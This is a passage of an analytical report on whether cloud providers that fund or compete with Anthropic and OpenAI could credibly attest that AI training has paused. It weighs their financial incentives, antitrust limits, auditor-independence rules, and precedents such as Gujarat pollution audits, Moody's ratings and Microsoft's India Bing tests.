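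If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, the company would fall about $19 billion short in the first year. After that, if the $450 billion in computing commitments covers the period to the end of 2030, the commitments would average about $117 billion a year and the shortfall about $65 billion. Anthropic would have a little under $20 billion left at the end of 2030. If revenue instead fell by a quarter each year after the first, the money would run out in the spring of 2030.

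Even in the worse case, then, Anthropic could pay its suppliers for more than three years. The estimate leaves out possible borrowing and the contracts that Anthropic may be able to end, which would give it longer. A joint pause might not reduce its revenue at all, since no rival would be releasing better models. A provider risks losing more from a reported breach that drives customers away than from a pause that everyone observes.

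### Payments that depend on growth

Providers will pay some of the money they have promised developers only if the developers keep growing. Amazon agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each released when Anthropic reaches a computing-capacity milestone. Amazon described the terms more vaguely in April, saying that up to $20 billion of future investment would depend on "certain commercial milestones". According to Rijo, revenue targets can apply to $30 billion of Google's funding, and Anthropic blacked out both those targets and Amazon's capacity figures.

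It is unclear how much more Google could invest. According to NDTV Profit, Google's purchase of shares at the listing would cut the notes it could still buy from $20 billion to $10 billion, whereas Observer's count left $20 billion.

A short pause would probably have little effect on Amazon's milestones, because they depend on capacity and construction crews can keep installing chips while Anthropic does no training. Google's revenue targets are a little more sensitive, because a pause could delay a new model that customers would have paid for. But freeing chips for inference could raise revenue if Anthropic has more demand than it can serve.

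The milestones give the developer a clearer reason to cheat than they give the provider to hide the cheating. If Anthropic misses one, it doesn't get the money, and Amazon keeps its $5 billion. Amazon would lose only if the terms let it buy Anthropic's shares below the market price. If it could convert a $5 billion note at half the market price, it would get $10 billion of shares, so a missed milestone would cost it a $5 billion gain. Some of the conversion prices are also redacted, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain would be or when a deadline is near. A relying party could ask for the dates of any milestones that fall within a pause, even if the amounts stayed secret.

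Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with equipment built around Google's chips, also lends it money under a $42 billion agreement. The loans are made through notes that Anthropic can use only to pay the quarterly fees on a chip lease. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. The rate rises to 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. A long pause would leave Broadcom with unused equipment and a growing loan to Anthropic.

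Microsoft has a different interest in OpenAI's growth, because OpenAI pays it a share of revenue. The reported rate is 20%, though neither company has confirmed it publicly. Under an April 2026 agreement, the payments continue until 2030, up to a maximum total. At 20%, each additional $10 billion of OpenAI's sales would bring Microsoft $2 billion, wherever OpenAI had trained the model.

Microsoft hasn't disclosed how much of the $10 billion came from revenue sharing and how much from cloud services. Its net revenue-share income was $865.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to leaked documents cited in appgefahren's *Microsoft*. Computing therefore probably made up most of its OpenAI revenue at that time. This share may have changed since, because OpenAI's sales have grown and the companies have revised the terms.

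The cap weakens the effect of a pause on Microsoft's income. If OpenAI would otherwise have reached the maximum well before 2030, a short delay in its sales would only postpone some payments, but if it were likely to fall short, Microsoft would permanently lose its share of every lost sale. Microsoft also receives a share of sales of existing models, which continue during a pause.

### Selling Claude through the clouds

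The developers depend on the providers in return. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their own cloud customers. They collect the payments and pass them on to Anthropic after deducting a fee, according to Hindustan Times. These sales produced about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 48% of Anthropic's revenue, up from 11% in 2023.

The fees appear to be substantial. Anthropic's payments to partners, including the cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Its total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in that earlier period was $120 million, so the payments can't have exceeded about $2.8 billion. If all of that went to the three clouds, they kept about 36 cents of each dollar of Claude they sold, or less if other partners received some of it.

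This business gives the providers a reason to accept a short pause, since they earn fees on inference and a pause can leave more chips for it. It also means they would lose more from a reported breach. If customers abandoned Claude because Anthropic had broken its word, Amazon would lose fees as well as computing sales. Amazon could recover some of those fees from customers who switched to OpenAI's models, which it sells through the same service, Bedrock. Millward (2026) reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy thinks Bedrock could grow as large as EC2, AWS's core computer rental service, and expects most customers to use several models. In December AWS also began letting customers in some regions run both developers' models in their own data centers, on equipment that AWS operates.

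Anthropic says in its filing that relying on a few cloud companies, some of them its investors, could create conflicts of interest. But that reliance also helps attestation by limiting how far Anthropic could punish a provider for an honest report. Anthropic can't easily cancel its contract with Amazon, and leaving the cloud marketplaces would put almost half of its sales at risk. Its most credible threat would be to give its next large order to another provider, as it did when it signed with SpaceX. OpenAI could make the same threat to Microsoft, which no longer has the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new contracts.

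## Providers that compete with the developers they host

If a developer broke its commitment and lost customers, some would switch to AI made by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. In the reporting model, r is the provider's gain from these customers, and the worked figures set it to zero. If r is large enough, a provider would profit from reporting a breach, and could also profit from reporting one that never happened.

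### The providers' own models

Microsoft has changed the most. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, called AI self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an August interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). In August and September Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, on 16,000 Nvidia chips for 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). In November it released seven models for coding, cybersecurity and other tasks. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) compares them by name with the products of companies Microsoft hosts. For example, it claims that MAI Code 2 reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*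 cautions that Microsoft chose the benchmarks and that temporary discounts may explain some of the price gap.

Google's Gemini competes most directly with ChatGPT and Claude. Amazon has sold its own Nova models alongside Claude since December 2024, but the Nova models do not appear to have challenged the leaders. SpaceX, which also hosts Anthropic, makes the Grok models.

The companies acknowledge this rivalry in their filings. Microsoft has listed OpenAI among its competitors in its annual reports since 2024. Anthropic calls its cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", Hindustan Times reported. It warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms. They might also favor their own models in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Access to capacity matters during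 a pause because a developer that gave up machines might have to wait to get them back.

### What a rival gains from a pause

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue last quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, so releasing a model late is expensive. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic does not intend to slow the frontier by itself. Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days, which is shorter than Anthropic's six-week delay.

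A provider that competes with the developer it hosts may want the developer's pause to last. Whether falsely reporting a breach would prolong the pause depends on who is relying on the provider's attestation. A government might order the developer to keep its machines off until it had explained the report. Another developer that had paused in return would probably start training again, and the provider would lose the advantage it had while both were stopped. In that case the provider might do better to keep quiet, even about a real breach.

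A provider could raise a false alarm using genuine readings. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would give about 40 false alarms in a two-week pause. A provider that competes with the developer could publish a few of those readings as grounds for suspicion, while one that owns part of the developer could dismiss a real detection as another false alarm. Providers would have little room to do either if the parties agreed on the alarm threshold before the pause began and the provider had to hand over every reading.

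A provider's false accusation is easier to expose than its silence about a real breach. A falsely accused developer has the logs to disprove the accusation and badly wants to do so, while most people who know about a real breach want to keep it secret. But a developer might have to reveal confidential details of its training to clear its name. Anthropic, which redacted evidence from METR's report, might accept some suspicion instead.

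A competitor could also misuse the evidence. Records detailed enough to confirm a pause would show when a training run started and ended and how many chips it used, giving the competitor a good idea of when the next model will arrive. Microsoft already uses what it knows about OpenAI to measure its own progress. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees in October that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, citing Business Insider, says the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology may permit this use, and nothing suggests that the information came from cloud records.

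In a closer precedent, the European Commission accused Amazon of using private data about independent sellers on its marketplace to guide its own competing retail business. Amazon disagreed, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use such data that way. A cloud provider asked to confirm that training has stopped could make a similar commitment, though outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it complied.

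### Which mistake each provider is likelier to make

Let φ be the share of the developer's lost value that moves to the provider's own AI business. Then r = φΔV, and the cost of reporting becomes:

A = (s − φ)ΔV + m

The provider owns all of its own AI business but only a fraction, s, of the developer. Leaving aside lost computing sales, it gains overall when the fraction of the developer's lost value that moves to its own products, φ, is larger than s. If a report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $166 billion, Google would lose $22 billion on its shares. If a fifth of the lost value moved to Gemini, Google would gain $33 billion and be $11 billion better off. Amazon would lose $44 billion on its shares and notes, so it would gain overall only if more than a quarter of the lost value moved to its own products.

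Nobody knows how large φ would be. Much of the value might go to the other developer, or disappear if the scandal damaged trust in AI generally. Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% on December 4, after bad news about OpenAI's revenue, adding about $65 billion to its value. The rise is consistent with value moving between the developers, although other news may have contributed.

The table shows the share of a fall in the developer's value that each provider would bear. If computing sales are unaffected, this share is also the value of φ at which reporting becomes profitable. The last column is a judgment based on this share as well as contracts and holdings in the other developer.

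| Provider | Developer it hosts | Share of the loss | Other interests | Likelier mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 24% | OpenAI brings in about 11% of its revenue | Missed breach |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 26%, with notes | Large computing contract, fees from selling Claude | Missed breach |
| Google | Anthropic | 13% | Large computing contract, but Gemini would gain customers | Missed breach, less strongly |
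| Amazon | OpenAI | 2% to 6% | $138 billion of contracts, but a large stake in Anthropic | Unclear |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | About 1% | Owns 24% of OpenAI | False alarm |
| Google | OpenAI | No reported stake | Gemini competes with ChatGPT | False alarm |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | No reported stake | Grok competes with Claude, but Anthropic's contracts are worth up to $120.5 billion | False alarm, if any |

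The contracts probably prevent most deliberate false alarms, since SpaceX would be risking $1.25 billion a month to embarrass a competitor. A provider is more likely to interpret ambiguous evidence harshly, because it could defend that as caution.

The 1% figure for Microsoft's stake is an estimate. Anthropic's valuation in February was $380 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). If Microsoft invested all of its promised $5 billion at that valuation, its stake, including the shares it bought at the listing, would now be worth about $23 billion, ignoring dilution.

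### Companies with money in both developers

Economists have argued for years about whether common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing companies, weakens competition. The best-known evidence concerns airlines. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that common ownership had raised US ticket prices by 3% to 7% on the average route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalyzed the data and concluded that the link between common ownership and prices came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines.

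The theory is less disputed. In the model that O'Brien and Salop published in 2000, the managers of company j maximize their own profit plus a fraction, λ, of the profit of each rival k:

λⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

Here βᵢₖ is investor i's share of company k's profits, and γᵢⱼ is the investor's influence over company j. An investor with no influence has a γ of zero, so it drops out of the formula however much it owns. Amazon has no votes or board seat at Anthropic, so Anthropic's managers have little reason to compete less aggressively with OpenAI for Amazon's benefit.

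A provider can influence a developer without holding votes. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks for material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy without controlling it. In November 2024 it concluded that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but did not control it. The CMA considered OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft's computing as well as the investment. It had closed its review of Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had material influence, because the deal was too small for UK merger rules. These decisions predate OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing. They suggest that Microsoft was the provider best placed to persuade its developer to end a breach privately, at least until OpenAI began buying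 more of its computing elsewhere.

An attestation depends most on how the investor behaves when it sees a breach. Suppose a provider owns 10% of each of two developers that have both promised to pause. One secretly trains a model that eventually takes $100 billion of value from the other. The provider gains $10 billion on one holding and loses $10 billion on the other, so it breaks even. If it reports the breach, the cheater loses $125 billion and the honest developer gains half of that, leaving the provider $6.25 billion worse off. An investor that owned 10% of only the honest developer would lose $10 billion by staying silent and gain $6.25 billion by reporting.

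Such a provider might still favor a pause by everyone. Developers spend much of their training budgets on taking customers from each other, which is wasteful for a provider with stakes in both, and an accident could destroy both holdings. But that spending is also the provider's revenue, which a pause of several years would cut. A provider with similar stakes in both would most likely support a short joint pause and overlook breaches by either developer, unless a secret run looked dangerous or seemed likely to end the pause. Even then, it could first ask the developer to stop.

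Amazon and Microsoft each hold much more of one developer than the other. Amazon's holding in Anthropic is worth at least six times its stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is worth about 13 times its stake in Anthropic. Nvidia, which bought shares alongside Anthropic's listing, is much closer to balanced. If it also invested the full $10 billion it had committed earlier, at the February valuation, it would hold roughly $60 billion of Anthropic and $45 billion of OpenAI. But Nvidia sells chips for training, so it has reason to dislike a long pause, and it doesn't usually run the developers' clusters, so it has little evidence to offer about one.

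### Whether rival providers could check each other

To make use of these biases, providers with opposite interests could inspect the same records. Microsoft's engineers would review Amazon's evidence about Anthropic, and Amazon's would review Microsoft's evidence about OpenAI. A report of no breach is much more convincing when the reviewer would have liked to find one.

The following numbers, also invented, illustrate how much this could help. Suppose the part-owner reports 30% of real breaches and raises a false alarm in 1% of genuine pauses, while the rival reports 95% of real breaches but raises a false alarm in 20% of genuine pauses. The relying party again starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of cheating.

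| Part-owner's finding | Rival's finding | Suspicion afterward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | No inspection | 7% |
| Clean | Clean | 0.5% |
| Clean | Breach | 27% |
| Breach | Clean | 17% |
| Breach | Breach | 94% |

Two clean findings would be very reassuring. But in about a quarter of cases, the part-owner would report no breach and the rival would allege one, leaving the relying party more suspicious than before. The calculation also treats the two findings as independent, which is optimistic when both providers are interpreting the same records.

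To help confirm that training has stopped, a rival provider has to inspect the records of the provider that part-owns the developer. Microsoft and Google each already host some work for the developer they have weaker ties to, but a developer planning to cheat would use machines owned by a friendlier provider.

Crossed holdings weaken the scheme only slightly, since each big provider favors one developer. The providers' dealings with each other are a bigger problem. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) showed that companies that compete in several markets can find it easier to avoid competing hard, because each can retaliate in all of them. If Microsoft accused Amazon of overlooking a breach by Anthropic, it could expect Amazon to be equally strict about OpenAI. Both might become lenient without ever discussing it. Many of the same index funds also own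 large stakes in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, but the airline dispute leaves it unclear whether this affects how executives behave.

Confidentiality would be harder to deal with. Amazon's records would show Microsoft how much capacity Amazon had delivered, how often its chips failed, and when Anthropic trained. Frontier developers usually treat pretraining measurements as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. When OpenAI published its own in November, Pachocki acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

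Microsoft replied by publishing its own base model's score on OpenAI's private test set, with OpenAI's permission, according to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). So rivals will sometimes exchange sensitive measurements voluntarily. But Microsoft graded its own model, and Pachocki's proposal for shared limits doesn't specify who would verify them, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026).

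Companies planning to merge partly solve this problem with a clean team, a small group that can study the other company's secrets but can't work on competing products for some time afterward. A clean team from Microsoft could inspect Amazon's records and report only whether it had found a breach. The team would still work for Microsoft, which would like to find a breach, and the scheme depends on that motive.

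### Antitrust limits on sharing the evidence

US and European competition laws restrict exchanges of sensitive information between competitors, including plans for future products, which are among the most sensitive kinds. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for colluding with Daimler on how well their diesel cars would clean exhaust gases. The companies had exchanged sensitive technical information and agreed not to do better than the law required. In a training pause, competitors would likewise agree to hold back a technology and check that the others were doing the same, though the pause would be meant to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' agreement led to dirtier cars.

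In the United States, a good motive might not protect an agreement to pause training from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe work. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. A private agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to pause could face the same objection, and providers that policed it could be drawn into the case. A developer that paused on its own and asked for an attestation would face much less legal risk.

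Guidance that US agencies withdrew in 2023 described a type of information exchange that they would not normally challenge. It was meant for health care, but companies in other industries also relied on it. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine figures from at least five companies, with none supplying more than 25%. An attestation that training has stopped would have failed most of these conditions, because it has to be recent and concerns one developer on one provider's machines.

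It would be safer to send the evidence to a neutral body that would tell the other providers only whether the attestation had held up. The US Department of Justice can also say in advance whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2014, the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar statement about attestations would remove much of the uncertainty in the United States, though it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or foreign regulators.

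### Google's statements about its own training

Google is both developer and provider when it trains Gemini, mostly on its own chips in its own data centers. If Google Cloud attested that Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Gemini, had stopped training, Google would be vouching for itself.

Google would have better evidence about its own training than any provider has about an outside customer's, because it holds the job logs, checkpoints and accounts for its whole fleet. It could probably tell RL from safety testing easily. But it would also bear the entire cost of admitting a breach. If the admission cost Google as much as a 10% fall in Anthropic's value, it would lose $166 billion, whereas the same fall at Anthropic would cost Google $22 billion through its shares. With a 50% chance of exposure, the penalty for lying would have to be more than $166 billion to make admitting the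 breach cheaper than lying. With a 90% chance, it would have to be more than $18 billion.

Google could separate its cloud staff from its model builders. That would help protect OpenAI's and Anthropic's secrets from DeepMind, but both units would still have the same shareholders and chief executive.

A joint pause by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be uneven, because Google hosts some of its rivals' computing and would hold evidence about both of them, while neither could offer comparable evidence about Google. OpenAI and Anthropic might reasonably refuse to let Google inspect their work unless someone outside Google could inspect its work on Gemini. Microsoft would be in the same position with its MAI models, Amazon with Nova and SpaceX with Grok.

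## Whether a part-owner can count as an independent verifier

If Google confirmed that its own laboratory had stopped training, few people would call that independent. A similar confirmation about OpenAI from Microsoft, which owns 24% of it, is harder to classify. Regulators of auditors, investment firms and online platforms have already had to decide when someone with an interest in the result can verify it.

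### Rules on independence in other fields

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must have an outside accountant audit their books. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* requires these auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". An auditor fails this test if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would doubt that it could judge the client impartially. When the SEC amended the rule in 2020, it cited the Supreme Court's reasoning in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984) that accounts must be accurate and the public must also believe that they are.

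The rule also automatically disqualifies an auditor that has a direct investment of any size in the client, including shares, notes and options. This would bar Amazon and Microsoft from auditing either OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google from auditing Anthropic. A direct business relationship with the client outside the auditor's professional services is disqualifying too. Google has no reported stake in OpenAI, but renting accelerators to OpenAI would probably disqualify Google.

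SEC staff warn in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* that an auditor may appear to have a direct interest in a client's results when the client has owed it large fees for a long time. The $7.2 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft in September may not have been overdue, but a company owed that much has an obvious interest in its customer's financial health.

The SEC takes a different approach to investment advisers who hold their clients' money. Each year, an independent accountant must make a surprise visit to verify that the assets exist. If the adviser or a related company is the custodian, meaning the firm that physically or electronically holds the assets, the adviser must also obtain an accountant's report on the custodian's internal controls, according to an SEC (2025) summary. The SEC adopted the present version of the rule in 2010, after the fraud by Bernard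 Madoff, whose own firm claimed to hold securities that it had never bought. The rule therefore allows a custodian to have a conflict of interest, provided that an independent accountant inspects its work.

A cloud provider resembles the custodian, because it holds the machines and keeps the records. Whether it would count as related to the developer depends on control, which the rule presumes when one company can vote 25% of another's shares. Amazon and Google have nonvoting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has fallen just below 25%, so none of the three would automatically trigger the extra report. That is a reason not to use the 25% test for attestations. The rule is meant to stop an adviser from telling the custodian what to write, but in a pause, a provider may shade its account without any instruction, to protect the value of its shares.

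Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers audits of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The chapter that contains it, *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, says auditors must have no conflicts of interest with the platform or any company connected to it. According to the consultancy Tremau, an auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services in the 12 months before the audit, must promise not to do so for 12 months afterward, can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The article limits the ban on non-audit services to those related to the matters under audit.

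Hosting is a non-audit service closely related to an audit of what ran on the hosted machines, so every provider that hosts the developer would fail this test, including one with no shares in it. A provider that owns shares couldn't pass by selling them. It would have to stop hosting the developer for a year, and would then no longer run the machines it was meant to report on. The European Commission applies the same conditions to subcontractors, so an independent auditor couldn't hire Amazon's engineers to examine Anthropic's work either.

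| Rule | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEC rule for auditors | Fails for both developers | Fails for both developers | Fails for Anthropic, and probably for OpenAI |
| SEC rule for custodians | Just under the 25% presumption at OpenAI | No presumption, because its Anthropic shares have no votes | No presumption, because its Anthropic shares have no votes |
| Article 37 | Fails for any developer it hosts | Fails for any developer it hosts | Fails for any developer it hosts |

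These rules also apply to audits of the three companies themselves. Each has public shareholders and at least one platform large enough to require an Article 37 audit, such as Bing, Amazon's store or Google Search, so each already pays outsiders to check its statements.

### What a provider's word is worth as evidence

Auditors accept evidence from people who would never qualify as auditors. When a company says it has $50 million in the bank, the auditor writes to the bank to check, a step called confirmation. The auditor, as the verifier, treats the bank's reply as evidence, weighs it against everything else, and signs the opinion.

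The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for US public companies, replaced its standard on confirmations in 2023. When it adopted the change, the PCAOB (2023) explained that the auditor chooses the item to confirm, sends the request directly to the other party, evaluates the answer, and follows up if it is missing or incomplete. The new standard, *AS 2310* (2023), has a separate section on keeping control of the process, so that the client can't intercept or write the replies. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 when €1.9 billion of its cash turned out not to exist. Its auditors had received fabricated bank confirmations through intermediaries under Wirecard's control.

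US auditing standards don't specify how much less weight to give a reply from an interested party. Under them, evidence from a knowledgeable outside source is more reliable if the source is independent of the company. An auditor who knows something about a respondent's motives or bias has to consider it when choosing whom to ask. Under the older standard, which applied until 2025, auditors had to be especially skeptical in certain situations, including when the respondent held a large part of the client's assets. An auditor with serious doubts has to find other evidence. By analogy, Amazon's attestation about Anthropic would count as evidence, and would be better than Anthropic's announcement alone, but an auditor wouldn't sign an opinion based on it.

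The comparison with a bank makes the provider look too credible in one respect. A bank that confirms a balance is admitting a debt to its customer and would lose money by overstating it, which makes the confirmation more believable. A part-owner that attests that training has stopped is saying what its shareholders would like to hear. Courts similarly give special credit to statements that people make against their own interests.

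For the same reason, a breach reported by a part-owner is much stronger evidence than a clean finding. In the example of two providers inspecting the same records, a clean finding from the part-owner alone lowered the suspicion of cheating only from 10% to 7%, whereas a reported breach would have raised it to 77%.

A confirmation also works best for facts that the respondent can read from its own records. Auditors often leave the amount blank for the respondent to fill in, since people will sign a figure they are given without checking it. A cloud provider's records could show, for example, that it supplied Anthropic with 12 million chip-hours in November, but concluding that Anthropic did no training that month requires someone to interpret power readings, network traffic and perhaps the developer's logs. A provider with a stake in the developer can reasonably supply the records, but someone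 else should draw the conclusion.

Even the records need testing, though, and the amount depends on how much a financial interest distorts what people report. Two very different industries provide good evidence on this.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Until an experiment that began in 2009, each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

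- The regulator's scheme assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust from factory chimneys, but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

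Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. Since the auditors were the same, this suggests that the incentives made the difference. But most of the changes were introduced together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

On these figures, auditors paid by the plants disclosed roughly one violation in eight, less than half the 30% rate assumed for a reluctant provider in the invented examples. If Amazon reported breaches at the same rate as the Gujarat auditors, and the other probabilities matched the first example, a clean attestation would lower a 10% suspicion of a breach only to about 9%.

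There are reasons to expect Amazon to do better than Gujarat's auditors. A plant could hire another auditor the following year, while Anthropic can't easily leave its contract. Amazon also has a far more valuable reputation to protect than the auditors, which were small, little-known firms. But telling the truth could cost Amazon tens of billions of dollars, while an auditor in Gujarat risked losing only a client.

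The Gujarat reforms also depended on a measurement that someone else could repeat. An engineer could put a probe in the same chimney soon afterward and see whether the first reading was plausible. Nobody can measure a chip's past activity, so a later check would need records made at the time by the provider or the developer. Random assignment is also limited, because only the company running the machines has their records. A randomly chosen witness couldn't replace Amazon, but the person who tests Amazon's records could be chosen at random.

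The most directly applicable result is that the plants cleaned up when they expected accurate reports. A developer might likewise be less tempted to train in secret if it thought its provider would report it.

### Moody's and its shareholders

The closest evidence on ownership comes from credit ratings, which are published opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's, one of the largest rating agencies, became a listed company in 2000. Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it from 2001 to 2010. Both also owned shares in many of the companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

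*Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) compared Moody's ratings of those companies' bonds with ratings from its main rival, Standard & Poor's, which belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill and didn't have the same shareholders. The study covered about 900 bonds, according to Forbes (2014). A company counted as linked if Berkshire or Davis had a substantial stake in it, with a threshold of 0.25%, and there were 62 such companies on average, InsuranceNewsNet reported.

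Moody's rated the linked companies' bonds more favorably than S&P and Fitch did. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that the gap grew with the size of the shareholders' stake and how long they had held it. Differences between the companies did not explain the gap, and neither did superior knowledge at Moody's, which would have made its more favorable ratings better predictions.

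Moody's also took an average of 71 days longer than S&P to downgrade linked bonds, according to the Financial Times. Moody's told the newspaper that "coincidental ownership" of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings and that it kept its analysts separate from its commercial side.

A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It used a weighted mix of other companies to estimate how ratings of companies linked to Berkshire would have moved if Moody's had not gone public. The actual ratings were significantly higher than the estimates, and the gap persisted.

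These studies are observational, so they can't rule out every other explanation as the Gujarat trial could. The comparison also assumes that S&P's ratings were about right, but bond issuers paid S&P for its ratings, just as they paid Moody's.

Moody's didn't always favor its owners. In April 2009 it cut the rating of Berkshire, its largest shareholder, by two steps, from Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). S&P, its main rival, kept Berkshire at its top rating until the following year. But this was a very public decision about a famous company during a financial crisis, and the conflict of interest was easy to see. Moody's had more room to favor a lesser-known company in which Berkshire owned some shares.

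A cloud provider that invests in a developer has a more direct link to it than Moody's had to the companies it rated. Moody's didn't own those companies, and its analysts had no obvious way to gain from pleasing Berkshire. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which could produce at least as much bias. But a rating is a matter of degree, so an analyst can be slightly too generous without saying anything false. An attestation that training has stopped is either true or false, which leaves less room for a slight bias in the final statement. There is still plenty of room for bias in deciding whether to investigate an odd power reading.

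Late reporting matters more for a training pause than for a bond. A provider that took 71 extra days to report a breach would report it after OpenAI's 11-day pause or Anthropic's six-week delay had ended.

### Microsoft's account of the Bing tests in India

Microsoft's own record shows how a provider's statements can hold up when outsiders start asking questions. In late 2022, some users in India complained on a Microsoft forum about the strange behavior of a chatbot in Bing, its search engine. Few people noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing in the West, the chatbot became notorious for unsettling conversations, and outsiders came across the old complaints. Microsoft's explanation then changed over time:

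| When | What Microsoft said |
| --- | --- |
| February 2023 | It had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020 |
| Later in 2023 | GPT-4 had gone through review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with OpenAI |
| 2024 | The India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model |
| Afterward | It had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India |

The first statement went to Semafor. Futurism's *Beta Busted* received a similar one only after publishing a story about the complaints. Microsoft described the safety board in its reply to a British government request for AI companies' safety policies. The two companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before release.

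The denial was a response to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He told the New York Times, in a story republished by the NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed the India tests had used an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval first, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw disputed this, saying Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

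Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian newspaper Madhyamam about an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. The investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, found that the test had bypassed the board and that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it.

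Microsoft had access to everything it needed to answer correctly in 2024, since it owned the product and the servers and no customer's privacy stood in the way. The spokesperson may have repeated what colleagues told him, and an answer to a reporter is very different from a signed attestation with penalties attached. But the denial was specific, and it was wrong about a fact that some people at Microsoft must have known. Users, journalists and a former employee of Microsoft's partner all helped correct it.

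OpenAI's behavior may be more relevant to a pause than Microsoft's. If these accounts are right, OpenAI knew that its partner had skipped a safety review they had both agreed to, and the public learned of it from a former employee more than a year later. At the time, Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and its exclusive cloud provider. Here the developer would have had to report the provider, the reverse of an attestation, but the commercial dependence is much the same.

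### Microsoft's reviews of an Israeli military customer

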